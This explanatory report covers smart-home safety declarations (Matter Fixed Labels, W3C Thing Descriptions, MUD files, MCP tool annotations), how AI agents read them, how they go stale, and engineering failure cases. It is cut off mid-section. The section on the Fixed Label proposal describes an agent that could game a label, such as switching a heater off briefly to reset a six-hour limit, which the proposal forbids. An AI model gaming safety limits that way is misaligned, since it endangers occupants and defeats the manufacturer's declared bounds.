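# Product safety declarations fixed at manufacture and how AI agents should treat them

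## What is a design-time safety declaration, and why would an AI agent read one?

A safety declaration is a machine-readable statement of a hazard, a limit or a condition of safe use for a product. It gives software the kind of information that manuals and warning labels give people, such as "Do not leave unattended" or "six hours at most". The party that writes it, usually the manufacturer, is called the provider. The intended reader is an AI agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out actions on a device for a user, such as turning on the heating before the user gets home. The agent works through a controller, which is the hub, app or platform that reads the device's data and sends it commands.

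A design-time declaration is one the provider writes before the product leaves the factory. Some of these declarations are frozen, meaning nobody can change them after the sale. The maker can still replace the product's firmware (the built-in software that runs its hardware) with an over-the-air (network) update. The owner can move the product to another room or put it to a new use, and investigators may find a hazard the designers missed. A declaration is stale when it no longer matches the product, its use or its known hazards.

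### Where warnings stand in machine safety

Safety engineers have long put little trust in warnings. The basic standard for safe machinery is ISO 12100, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2010 edition remains in force while a revision is being drafted. The British standards body BSI published a recent draft, *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026), in July. An earlier draft, ISO (2025), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. The designer reduces risk in a fixed order, which the standard calls the three-step method.

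The designer first tries to remove or reduce the hazard through the design itself. A heater, for example, might use a heating element that never gets hot enough to set fire to cloth. If this is impractical or not enough, the designer adds guards and protective devices, such as a grille or a switch that cuts the power when the heater tips over. Some risk will still remain, and the designer describes this residual risk in the "information for use", which covers manuals, markings, signals and written warnings. A safety declaration is part of this third step.

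The order follows from how reliably each measure works. A safe design tends to stay safe, but guards can fail, people can defeat them, and users may not follow the safety information. ISO (2003) gave the same reason in nearly the same words, so the reasoning is well established. The 2025 draft forbids designers from substituting information for the first two steps and notes that a warning reduces risk only when the user acts on it.

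European Union law contains the same sequence. The Machinery Regulation, as published by EUR-Lex, tells manufacturers to eliminate hazards, then protect against what they cannot eliminate, then inform users of the rest, "in the order given". According to tekom Europe's *New Machinery Regulation* (2023), a paper from the European association for technical communication, the Regulation takes over from the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and opens the door to digital instructions. (A plain space heater has no moving parts and so is not a machine in ISO's sense, but the reasoning carries over.)

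ISO's draft also requires markings to be unambiguous, and a sign with only the word "Danger" is not acceptable. The information must relate clearly to a specific model, down to the serial number if necessary. The equivalent for a machine-readable declaration is its applicability, meaning the models, firmware versions and conditions of use it covers.

### The Fixed Label proposal

Very different products can look alike to a controller. For example, a heater and a lamp on smart plugs are both just on/off switches. Jang-woo starts from this problem in *Proposal*, a post on Google's Nest community forum that sets out a plan to add safety declarations to Matter. Matter is the Connectivity Standards Alliance's smart-home standard, which lets products from many makers work with the same controllers. An agent can read the name the owner gave the plug, but the owner can change it at any time, so Jang-woo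 considers it no basis for a safety decision.

Manufacturers know their devices' limits. *A Paradigm Shift in Matter IoT Development*, a version of the plan on the forum of the home-automation platform Home Assistant, says the problem is that manufacturers write maximum running times and shut-off conditions into firmware, where nothing outside the device can read them. Manufacturers also no longer know who will operate their products. *Manifesto*, another of the project's texts, lists the big assistants and "a personal agent someone built tonight" as possible operators.

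Jang-woo, who publishes under the name AnnaSoft, developed the plan in a series of posts. Two posts on the forum of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, contain most of the reasoning. They are *Making the Physical World Callable for AI* and a longer consolidation from May 2026, *Physical AI Safety*. The plan uses an existing Matter field called Fixed Label, a list of short label-and-value pairs that the manufacturer fills in and that users can read but not edit. Jang-woo would use it for whatever someone still has to consider at the moment of use, after the manufacturer has added the safety circuits and set the physical limits. ISO calls this residual risk, and *Physical AI Safety* compares the contents to a user manual. The manufacturer includes only facts that an AI must always know when it handles the action, and writes nothing if there are none.

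Three of the sample labels in the first of the two posts suit a space heater. "No-unattended" is a condition, "Max-6h-cont" is a limit of six hours' continuous running, and "High-heat-gen" is a hazard. The heater is a fair test case because its danger is ordinary. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Keep Warm and Safe This Winter* estimates that portable heaters were involved in an average of 1,600 fires, with 70 deaths and 150 injuries, each year from 2020 to 2022.

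Around the Fixed Label, Jang-woo builds a division of ownership. For the heater it would look like this:

| Element | Who owns it | On the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Action name | Manufacturer | "Keep Warm" |
| Fixed Label | Manufacturer | "No-unattended", "Max-6h-cont", "High-heat-gen" |
| User Label | User | "When putting the child to sleep" |
| Approval to act | User | Consent to run the heater at bedtime |
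| Mapping | Agent | Connecting the bedtime request to "Keep Warm" |

The agent owns only the last row. It may notice that the user turns on the heater every evening and suggest a routine, but the routine does not exist until the user agrees to it. The rule for the manufacturer's part is stricter. The agent must not "extend, infer, or optimize" Fixed Labels. Jang-woo does not define these three verbs, but they would presumably stop the heater's agent from deciding that a seventh hour is harmless on a cold night, copying a limit from a similar heater, or switching the heater off for a minute every six hours to restart the count.

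The argument for the rule is about accountability more than accuracy. *Physical AI Safety* considers who would be responsible for the remaining 0.01% of cases if an agent inferred physical limits correctly 99.99% of the time. After an accident, an investigator could establish only that the AI guessed wrong. If the manufacturer and the user have each declared their part, the investigator can trace who declared what and where the agent let the action through. The paper also assigns responsibility for each kind of gap, which is a matter for product liability law.

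To make gaps visible, the same text sets nine questions that need answers before an action may run. They ask for:

- the intent of the action and its physical effect
- the boundaries it must never cross
- the context in which it is valid
- the event that starts or stops it
- progress towards its goal
- its maximum duration
- what starting it would affect, and whether stopping it would cause a problem

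Most of the answers should exist by the time the product ships. If one is missing, the agent blocks the action and asks. In the text's example, a system declines to turn on a heater because the action can produce high temperatures, the manufacturer restricts remote operation, and nobody can confirm that the user is there. The system tells the user why and suggests checking the room first.

The rule against inference is hard to follow, though, because the labels are so short. Jang-woo leaves the wording to each manufacturer and wants the agent to read it as it stands. But "No-unattended" doesn't specify whether a parent asleep in the next room counts as attending the heater. CPSC advises people to turn heaters off when sleeping. An agent that applied this advice to the bedtime routine would probably be acting safely, but it would also be adding to what the label says. *Physical AI Safety*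 partly addresses the problem by having the agent ask the user about vague labels. For "High-heat-gen", the agent asks at what temperature, or after how long, the heater should shut off. This keeps the agent from guessing, but it leaves an engineering question to someone who probably knows less about the heater than its manufacturer does.

Home Assistant users raised a different objection. One replied to Jang-woo that agents already control homes through the platform, which translates between devices and can give an AI all the context it needs, so a device's meaning should be defined there rather than in the device. This answers the lamp-and-heater problem well, since an owner can tell the platform which is which, but it handles limits less well. The platform won't have this model's six-hour limit unless somebody copies it from the manual.

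### A declaration is not an enforced limit

An enforced limit is one that the hardware or software imposes whatever the agent decides. ISO calls one kind a limiting device, which prevents a machine from exceeding a designed limit such as a speed or a pressure. If the heater contains a timer that cuts the current after six hours, the element will cool down even if an agent keeps sending "on" commands. A "Max-6h-cont" entry in a Fixed Label does not cut the current. *Making the Physical World Callable for AI* states that a Fixed Label is not an execution rule and does not enforce behaviour.

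Jang-woo's own software, anna-soft's *Nemo & Anna*, lets a developer describe an action in a short structured file, and a program on a small, cheap chip builds a working Matter device from it. In the sample file for a baby's mobile, one line stops the motor after 30 minutes and another keeps it from starting while a heater is on. The device enforces both limits itself. It only declares safety warnings such as "thermal-risk" in the Fixed Label, and the platform has to interpret them.

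A commenter on *AI ethics is everywhere. Execution models are nowhere. So I built one*, an earlier post about the same file format, argued that writing constraints down is easy but getting a language model to follow them is hard. A model that merely reads "no_water" and is supposed to comply has been given "a system prompt with curly braces", meaning ordinary instructions in a different notation. Jang-woo replied that the format is meant to settle whether an action may run at all before it is executed. That would answer the objection if a separate program made the decision. But when another participant compared the scheme to a hard-coded gate, Jang-woo rejected the comparison and wrote that the AI still decides, within bounds. If so, the objection stands, and the label protects people only to the extent that the agent follows it.

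Declaring a restriction is still useful when the device could enforce it, and even more so when it could not. An agent that knows about the six-hour limit can plan the night's heating around it instead of finding the house cold at four in the morning. A heater without a presence sensor cannot enforce "No-unattended", but an agent with access to door locks and motion sensors may have a fair idea of whether anyone is home.

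### Constant for life, or easily updated?

The proposal is not a recognised standard. Jang-woo offered the first text "not as a finished standard" and calls the second an exploratory design memo, acknowledging in it that there is no formal proof that nine questions are enough. Matter provides the field but does not standardise what individual labels mean. The proposal matters mainly for its clear argument for declarations that nobody can alter, and for its contradiction on that point, rather than for its influence.

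*Making the Physical World Callable for AI* describes Fixed Labels as "Hard-coded at the time of production" and constant for the lifetime of the device. Jang-woo considers this a strength because safety limits are facts, not "negotiable states", and the manufacturer's boundaries still apply when the device changes owner. *Physical AI Safety* recommends Matter's labels to manufacturers, but ends by saying that certified products "can be easily updated via OTA" (over the air). This probably means that a manufacturer could add labels to products already in people's homes, in which case the labels are not constant for the device's lifetime.

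One way to reconcile the two is to distinguish "read-only" from "unchangeable". Users and agents might be unable to edit a label while the manufacturer can still replace it along with the firmware. Whether Matter works like that depends on its technical rules. In *Manifesto*, the controller reads the declaration once, when the owner first connects the device, and caches it permanently, yet a developer can later change what the device does by editing a file. The controller would then still have the declaration for the old behaviour. ISO's draft for machinery, by contrast, requires the information for use to change to match a remote software update.

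Suppose the heater's maker learns, two winters after the sale, that a connector overheats after four hours. It publishes an advisory, which is a later notice from a provider or an authority that adds to, corrects or withdraws a declaration. The label in the heater still reads "Max-6h-cont". If the label is frozen, attackers and careless installers can't raise the six-hour limit to twelve, but the maker can't lower it to four either. Pinning has a similar effect in the controller, which accepts only the exact version of a description that someone approved earlier. It usually checks the version by comparing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text.

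Should such labels be frozen at all, given that freezing them prevents changes in either direction? What should an agent do at the start of the fifth hour if the label permits two more hours but the agent has some reason to think the label is out of date?

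## Which device description formats can change after sale, and who can change them?

A Fixed Label in Matter is read-only, but Matter's rules let the manufacturer change it after the sale by sending the device new firmware. Manufacturers can also describe a product to software in other formats, which differ in where the description is kept. A Thing Description, a web standard, may be stored on the device or in a shared directory. A Manufacturer Usage Description is a file on the manufacturer's server. In the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools, the program that offers a tool also supplies its description. Where a description is stored largely determines who can correct a mistake and how soon an agent learns of the correction.

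### What "Fixed" means in Matter

A Matter device arranges its data in clusters, which are groups of related values and commands, such as On/Off and Fixed Label. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Specification R1.0* (2022) gives each value an access rule, which determines who may read or write it, and sometimes a "quality", which describes how the value behaves. A value with the Fixed quality is read-only and never changes "unless the program image changes". The program image is the firmware, so a firmware update may change even a Fixed value.

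The standard defines the Fixed Label cluster and the Fixed quality separately, so the cluster's name doesn't prove that its labels have the quality. Either way, the heater's manufacturer could replace "Max-6h-cont" with "Max-4h-cont" through an over-the-air update, provided the heater can still receive one. If the label list has the Fixed quality, the definition permits a change with new firmware. If it doesn't, the manufacturer has more freedom, because none of Matter's other qualities stops a value from changing.

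One of the specification's own examples seems to conflict with the idea that Fixed Labels are set permanently at the factory. A bridge, which connects products from other wireless systems such as Zigbee to a Matter network, can use a Fixed Label of "room" and "bedroom 2" to show which lamps belong together. The manufacturer can't know which room a buyer will put a lamp in, so the bridge has to fill in this label in the home, probably from groups that the owner set up in the bridge maker's app. In another example, a light fitting has one lamp pointing up and one pointing down, which the manufacturer does know in advance.

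Bridges also make it unclear who wrote a label. An older heater behind a bridge appears to controllers as a Matter device, but the bridge supplies its Matter description, including any labels. Labels have no author field, so an agent that reads "Max-6h-cont" can't tell whether the six hours came from the company that tested the heater or the company that made the bridge. Of the two companies, only the bridge's maker could change the figure with an update.

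Matter's User Label cluster holds text pairs in the same format as the Fixed Label, but controllers with the right permission can write to it. *Manifesto* stores the name of an action there, even though Jang-woo's plan makes the manufacturer the owner of that name. A controller could rename a heater's "Keep Warm" action to "Night Light" without changing the heater's limits in the Fixed Label. If the safety labels come from the project's editable file and have the Fixed quality, editing that file to change them would break Matter's rule, because the program image would stay the same.

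The basic label structure appears not to have changed in later editions of Matter. The standard requires a cluster's revision number to rise with any non-editorial change to its text. The *label.Label.Base* documentation page for matter.js, an open-source implementation, cites the Matter 1.3 text and still gives the structure as revision 1. In the release notes for Matter 1.6 (June 2026), the Connectivity Standards Alliance promises that devices can report "capabilities and operating limits more consistently", but it doesn't name the fields involved. Dedicated fields for limits would help an agent more than free text does, because every manufacturer would have to express a six-hour maximum in the same way.

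An agent also needs a platform that passes the labels on. In *Multi-Generic Switch in Matter*, a thread on the developer forum of the chip maker Nordic Semiconductor, a support engineer relays from the developers that not all ecosystems support the Fixed Label cluster, and points to Google Home's list of unsupported features. Google's *FixedLabel*, a reference page for app developers, does describe a programming interface for the labels, but that doesn't mean Google's own app or assistant reads them before turning on a heater.

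How a manufacturer can change a label depends on how it built the product. The sample code discussed in *Multi-Generic Switch in Matter* is meant only for testing and has its labels written directly into the program. A manufacturer that did the same would have to build and distribute new firmware to correct even one word.

### What 16 characters cannot hold

Each entry in a Matter label list has a label and a value, each with at most 16 characters. A post in *Matter On/Off Plug-in Unit*, a Home Assistant forum thread, gives two examples for safety information: "risk" with the value "high", and "auto-off" with the value "300s". Both fit the limit, but they are unclear. The first doesn't identify the risk, and the second might mean either that the device enforces a limit by switching itself off after five minutes or that the agent has to switch it off.

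The heater's labels fit too, but the additions that would make them easier to interpret or correct soon run out of room:

| Text | Characters | Fits in one part? |
|---|---:|---|
| Max-6h-cont | 11 | Yes |
| No-unattended | 13 | Yes |
| 2026-12-05T09:00Z (a date and time) | 17 | No |
| Do not leave unattended | 23 | No |
| Max 4h if firmware below 2.1 | 28 | No |
| A SHA-256 hash, in the usual notation | 64 | No |

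A manufacturer can spread a statement over several entries. "Do not leave" could be the label and "unattended" the value. Conditions are harder to split safely, because Matter has no rule for how one entry qualifies another. If the heater may run for six hours only in a room below 25 °C, its maker might write "max-run" and "6h" in one entry, then "if-room-below" and "25C" in the next. An agent could miss the connection and allow six hours in a hot room. To make the connection, it would have to infer something the labels don't state, which Jang-woo's plan forbids.

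The same shortage of space limits corrections. A short date would fit, but Matter doesn't reserve an entry for one, so a reader couldn't tell whether "2026-12-05" was the date of manufacture, the last safety review or expiry. A web address for a fuller notice would rarely fit, since "https://" alone takes up half the space.

### Thing Descriptions and the word "safe"

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published *Web of Things (WoT) Thing Description 1.1* in December 2023. A Thing Description is a structured text file that lists what a device can measure, do and report, along with the address for each operation. It has no 16-character limit and can attach a minimum, a maximum and a unit to a value, so a heater's maker could list six hours as the maximum duration of "Keep Warm". A controller could then compare a request with that number instead of working out what "cont"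 stands for.

The standard has a field for the description's version and, optionally, the version of the template behind it. Other fields hold the dates the description was created and last modified. All of these fields are optional, so a valid description may not show how old it is. To state the firmware version, a manufacturer has to use a term from outside the standard's vocabulary.

W3C's companion standard, *Web of Things (WoT) Discovery*, covers where software finds the file. A device can host its own description, which new firmware can replace. Or a directory can store descriptions for a whole building or company, and anyone with permission to update the directory can change them. A directory entry can have an expiry time, which the description itself lacks.

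The two arrangements can produce conflicting copies. The heater might serve a new description after a firmware update while the directory still has the old one, or a building manager might correct the directory after an advisory while the heater keeps serving its original file. The more recent modification date is a reasonable clue to which copy to use, but it isn't proof, because someone may have edited the directory copy only to fix a spelling mistake.

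A device description can mark an action as "safe", but this means only that running the action doesn't change the device's internal state. The default is false. Asking a heater to calculate its energy use would probably qualify. Turning on a heater or a lamp would not, so an agent can't use the field to tell which of the two is more dangerous. An action marked safe can also still harm people. Returning a picture from a bedroom camera, for example, might leave the camera's state unchanged and still be a serious intrusion.

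### A file on the manufacturer's server

The Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) format keeps the description text off the device. *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) defines the format for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. MUD covers network access, not heat or fire. For example, a light bulb may need to contact the service behind its phone app, but it doesn't need to contact a printer. Its maker can list the connections it needs so that the network can block the rest. The format allows extensions, and its way of handling change would suit a running limit just as well.

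When the device joins a network, it supplies a web address. A program called a MUD manager downloads the file at that address, checks the signature and configures the nearest network switch to match. The manufacturer can edit the file without touching the device. If the heater's limit were in a file like this, the manufacturer could change it from six hours to four for every heater that used the address, including heaters that can't receive new firmware.

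The manufacturer can only recommend the rules in a MUD file. Lear and colleagues describe the contents as "not directives, but suggestions", and the MUD manager may ignore part or all of the file. The file is only a declaration until the network's administrator accepts it and the manager applies its rules. The network then enforces them whatever the device tries to do.

Of the formats here, MUD has the most complete set of fields for judging whether a description is current. The file must include the date the manufacturer generated it and state whether the manufacturer still supports the product. A product counts as unsupported if the manufacturer intends never to update its software or never to update the file. An agent could usefully treat unsupported status as a warning to look elsewhere for news about hazards.

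The cache-validity field sets how many hours the manager must wait after downloading a file before it checks for a new version. The default is 48 hours, and the maximum for a supported product is 168 hours (one week). If the manager downloaded the heater's file on Monday morning and the maker shortened the six-hour limit that afternoon, the manager could keep using the old limit until Wednesday. The wait reduces network traffic, but two days is a long time to leave an urgent hazard uncorrected.

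The old copy doesn't expire when the wait ends, and the manager may keep it. If a download fails, Lear and colleagues recommend treating the existing file as safe to use "at least for a time", but they leave the choice to whoever runs the network. The cause could be an internet fault, and cutting off every device during a fault would also do harm. However, an attacker could also be blocking the download.

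The file can include the firmware version it applies to. However, the manufacturer must leave that field out if the device can receive new firmware but not a new address for the file, as happens when the address is part of a certificate installed at the factory. Otherwise, a heater updated to version 2 would still point to a file marked version 1. The rule prevents that error, but it also means that files for such devices don't show which firmware they apply to.

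### Why editing one file isn't always enough

Changing a MUD file can expose devices that share it but run older firmware. *Authorized update to MUD URLs* (Richardson, Pan and Lear, 2026) describes a device whose old firmware has a remote-login service with a default password or none. The original MUD file blocks access to the service, so the weakness does little damage. The manufacturer then adds proper passwords in new firmware and edits the file to let more people log in. Devices still running the old firmware also receive the new permission, so attackers can reach their unprotected service.

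The same thing could happen with the heater. Suppose its maker fixes the overheating connector with new firmware that reduces the power, then raises the limit in the file from four hours back to six. Heaters with the old firmware use the same file, so they get the longer limit without the fix. Their owners may have good reason to delay the update, since Richardson and colleagues point out that updates can mean downtime and new risks, and that owners often need time to evaluate them first.

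Removing a permission causes a milder problem. A device with old firmware keeps making connections that the new file forbids, and the network reports it as misbehaving. Administrators who receive enough of these false alarms may start to ignore real ones. Even a bug fix in an encryption library can change a device's traffic enough to make a detailed description wrong.

The alternative is to give each firmware version its own file and have the device switch to a new address. How easily it can do this depends on where the address comes from:

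- In a factory certificate, the manufacturer's signature protects the address, but replacing it in a device that is already in its box is difficult.
- In the messages a device sends when it joins a network, new firmware can change the address, but so can malware.
- On a printed QR code, malware can't reach the address, but neither can an update, and people sometimes attach the wrong sticker.

The addresses that are hardest to forge are therefore also the hardest to correct. As a compromise, Richardson and colleagues propose that the manager accept only some changes of address. The manager treats the first file it trusts as the root and records who signed it. It accepts a later address if only the last part differs from the root's address and a signer with the same name and certificate authority has signed the new file. A toaster's address could change to another file in the same folder, but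 not to a folder on a stranger's server. To make a bigger change, the manufacturer has to put the new address in a file that the manager already accepts.

The manager keeps the signer and location fixed but lets the text change, whereas pinning a description would fix the text itself. Checking only the signer would be too weak because many manufacturers sign the files for all their products with one key. Malware in a refrigerator could then present the address of the same brand's washing machine and gain the washing machine's permissions. The address rule prevents this as long as the manufacturer keeps its products in separate folders.

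Old files remain a danger even with both checks, because their signatures are also valid. Malware could return a device to an earlier file with looser rules, which is called a rollback attack. Richardson and colleagues recommend that the manager keep a list of the addresses it has seen and flag any device that goes back to an earlier one. This would stop an attacker from restoring a heater's six-hour limit after the maker had moved to a four-hour file.

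The proposal was still a draft in mid-2026. *Authorized update to MUD URLs* (Richardson, Pan and Lear, 2025) had reached version 13 in one IETF working group before the work moved to another. Version 02 of the replacement came out on 3 May 2026, and the IETF's *IOT Operations (iotops)* listed it that month as a working-group document. *IOT Operations (iotops) Internet Drafts* gives September 2026 as the target for submitting it to the steering group that approves IETF standards. The draft was on the agenda for the July meeting in Vienna, but the minutes (IETF, 2026) mark it "not presented". At the same meeting, Lear asked what would improve adoption of MUD, so the basic format still seems to need users as well as refinements.

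### Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives AI applications a common way to use outside tools. A program called a server offers the tools and sends the application a list of their names, descriptions and inputs. A smart-home server might offer one tool that reads a room's temperature and another that turns on the heater. The agent may never see the heater's Matter labels unless the server's author includes them.

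An MCP server can add annotations to each tool, including hints about whether the tool only reads data, whether it may make destructive changes, and whether repeating a call has any further effect. These hints suit files and databases better than appliances because MCP contrasts destructive changes with ones that only add something. Turning on a heater isn't read-only and could set fire to a curtain, but a developer could reasonably mark it as non-destructive because it deletes and overwrites nothing.

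Under the November 2025 MCP specification, applications are to treat these hints, called annotations, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The rule is sensible because the author may be the manufacturer, a smart-home company or a hobbyist. But even a trusted author's information may be out of date. For example, an honest developer who copied the heater's limit from its 2024 manual may not have heard later news about the connector.

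Whoever runs the server can change a tool's description or annotations at any time without updating the heater's firmware. The server can notify the application that its list of tools has changed, and the application can then request the list again. In the November 2025 specification, individual tools have no version number, modification date or expiry date, so to find out what has changed, an application must keep the earlier description and compare it with the new one.

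### How a controller can freeze a label that the device has changed

An agent usually works from information that the controller has stored, so correcting the text at its source may not be enough. For example, new firmware might correct the heater's label from "Max-6h-cont" to "Max-4h-cont" while the controller keeps the old label, which it read when the owner set the heater up.

A Matter controller can detect in two ways that its copy of a cluster is out of date. Each cluster has a data version, a counter that the device must increase whenever any value in the cluster changes. The controller can store this number with its copy and include it in the next request, so that the device sends the cluster's data only if it has changed. The controller can also subscribe to the cluster, so that the device reports changes without waiting for a request.

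Both methods depend on what the controller does. The counter doesn't help if the controller never reads the labels again. A subscription can break when the device restarts, which commonly happens after a firmware installation, so an update that corrects a label can also end the subscription that would have delivered the correction to the controller. Matter permits the controller to subscribe again but doesn't require it to.

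The permanent cache in *Manifesto* would rule out both methods. When the user gives a voice command, the platform can add the cached text to the language model's instructions, however old the text is. Permanent storage is the project's own design choice, and it leaves Matter's means of refreshing data unused.

With such a controller, the agent would start the fifth hour still calculating that the heater could run for two more. If the new firmware also cuts the current after four hours, the room gets cold. If it changes only the declaration, the heater keeps running and the connector overheats, even though the manufacturer's correction has reached the house.

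Controllers in the same home could hold different versions of the limit. If one assistant subscribed again after the update while another kept its old copy, the permitted running time would depend on which assistant the owner spoke to. The data version can't show how old either copy is, because it starts from a random number and counts every change in the cluster. It shows that something has changed, but not what or when.

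Storing the firmware version with the labels is a more useful precaution. Matter devices report their software version in a separate cluster, and a controller could read the labels again whenever that version changed. This would supply some of the applicability information the labels lack. It wouldn't help if the manufacturer learned of a hazard but issued no new firmware, because the heater's labels and version number would stay the same.

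Copies in the other formats can also outlast a correction. A Thing Description directory may keep an old file after the device has a new one, and an MCP application may ignore a notice that the tools have changed. With MUD, the device doesn't signal when the manufacturer edits the file at an existing address, so the manager has to check it regularly. Richardson and colleagues propose that the manager follow the caching time from the manufacturer's web server, but treat anything under an hour or over a month as out of range.

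An expiry date would at least limit how long a controller could rely on an old copy. Matter 1.6 lets thermostats receive suggestions that apply only for a limited time, but a Fixed Label has no expiry field. MUD's cache validity prompts a new check but leaves the old file usable, so it is weaker than signed metadata that software must reject after an expiry date.

### The formats compared

| Format | Who writes it | Place of storage | What can change it after sale | Version, date, expiry and applicability |
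|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter Fixed Label | The manufacturer, or a bridge for the products behind it | The device or bridge | New firmware; a bridge may also fill in labels in the home | A change counter for the cluster; no date, expiry or applicability field |
| Matter User Label | The user, through a controller | The device | Any controller with permission to write | The same kind of counter; no date, expiry or applicability field |
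| W3C Thing Description 1.1 | Usually the manufacturer, an installer or an operator | The device, a directory or both | New firmware for the device's copy; anyone with update rights for the directory's copy | Optional version and modification date; expiry only in a directory; firmware version only through added terms |
| Manufacturer Usage Description | The manufacturer or a system integrator | The manufacturer's web server, with the address on the device | An edit to the file, or a change of address | Required date and support status; a waiting time between checks; optional model and firmware version |
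| MCP tool annotations | The server's author | The server | Whoever runs the server, at any time | None for an individual tool in the November 2025 specification |

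## How does a declaration that was true at manufacture become false?

A declaration can become outdated when a new hazard is discovered, people start using the product differently, the product itself changes or a built-in date passes. Newly discovered hazards lead to many product recalls. A manufacturer can correct a declaration only after somebody notices that it is wrong.

Official inquiries into a lost rocket, a failed missile defence and an airliner crash show how a change of use or design can make a reasonable assumption false. Expired certificates in streaming devices and PCs show what happens when only the date changes. In each case, engineers settled on a limit or an assumption that other people or machines later relied on, though none of the cases involved an AI agent or a smart-home label. To compare them with a label fixed at manufacture, it helps to ask whether anyone had written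 the assumption down, whether anyone could see it at the point of use, and whether being able to edit it would have helped.

### Ariane 5: an assumption from an earlier rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system was almost the same as the one on Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred.

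Part of the software aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for 50 seconds after the switch to flight mode so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late pause. A normal alignment takes 45 minutes or more, which could make the team miss a short launch window. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software. As a result, the alignment program ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when its results served no purpose.

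One of those results was a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, which the software converted to an integer. If the number was too large, the conversion failed. The engineers had found seven variables that could fail this way and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and because they believed these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

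That belief was correct for Ariane 4. Ariane 5 accelerated faster at first and flew a different path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number passed the limit and the backup unit shut down. The active unit ran the same software and shut down about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket broke up under the aerodynamic forces.

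The project partners had agreed on the assumption, but the Board found no justification for it in the source code. It concluded that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody had intended this. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's requirements. As a result, nobody tested the unit against that trajectory, and the large simulations of the whole flight used a software substitute for the unit.

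The Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a "declaration of limitation", similar to a safety declaration, stating the restrictions that follow from how it was built. Such a document would have exposed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory.

A declaration that can't be edited stays true longer if it includes the conditions behind its conclusion. Suppose the Ariane 4 engineers had written that the alignment software was valid only up to a certain horizontal velocity. That statement would still have been true for Ariane 5, and an engineer could have compared the figure with the planned flight. If they had written only "no protection needed", the statement would have become false as soon as the software moved to the new rocket. The label "Max-6h-cont" states a conclusion, presumably from tests in a room of a certain size and temperature, but omits those conditions.

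### The Patriot at Dhahran: a few hours became a hundred

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks targets by radar and fires missiles at them. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery protecting the air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, traces the failure to how the battery kept time. The Army had designed the Patriot for use in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. It expected crews to move often and run the system for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, crews kept batteries in permanent positions and used them against Scuds, which flew at about five times the speed of sound.

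After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be next and searched only that part of the sky. The prediction depended on the target's speed and the time of the last detection. The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the computer had to convert into a real number. Its 24-bit registers could not hold the result exactly, so each conversion lost a little precision. The loss grew the longer the system ran.

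| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The clock lost slightly less than a millionth of a second every second, and each thousandth of a second of error moved the search area by two metres. The error would hardly have mattered in a stay of three or four hours, but the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

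The Army had learned of the problem two weeks earlier. US commanders had decided against attaching data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used them. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the search area after eight hours. The office finished a software correction on 16 February. On 21 February, it told Patriot users that "very long run times" could throw off the targeting and that new software was on its way. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

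The message gave no figure for "very long". Officials thought more detail was unnecessary because they assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough for it to lose targets. They could have worked out a figure from what they already knew. The Patriot could not track a Scud once the search area had shifted by 50%, and a shift of 20% every eight hours would reach that point after 20 hours. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero.

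An editable declaration would probably have helped a great deal in this case. The corrected software needed wartime air and ground transport, and each installation put a battery out of action for at least an hour or two. The Army could have sent an instruction to restart every eight hours as soon as it had confirmed the Israeli data. It did send a message, but the message didn't include a number of hours. Being able to revise a declaration is of little use if the person revising it assumes that users already behave sensibly. An agent that read "avoid very long run times" would know no better than the crew when to restart.

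### The 737 MAX: the product changed and its assessment did not

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air).

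When Boeing first assessed the hazards of MCAS in late 2012, the function could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. Boeing's pilots tried an unwanted activation in a simulator, and the company rated it "Major", the second-lowest of four levels of severity. In March 2016, Boeing raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees at low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall, but it kept the "Major" rating.

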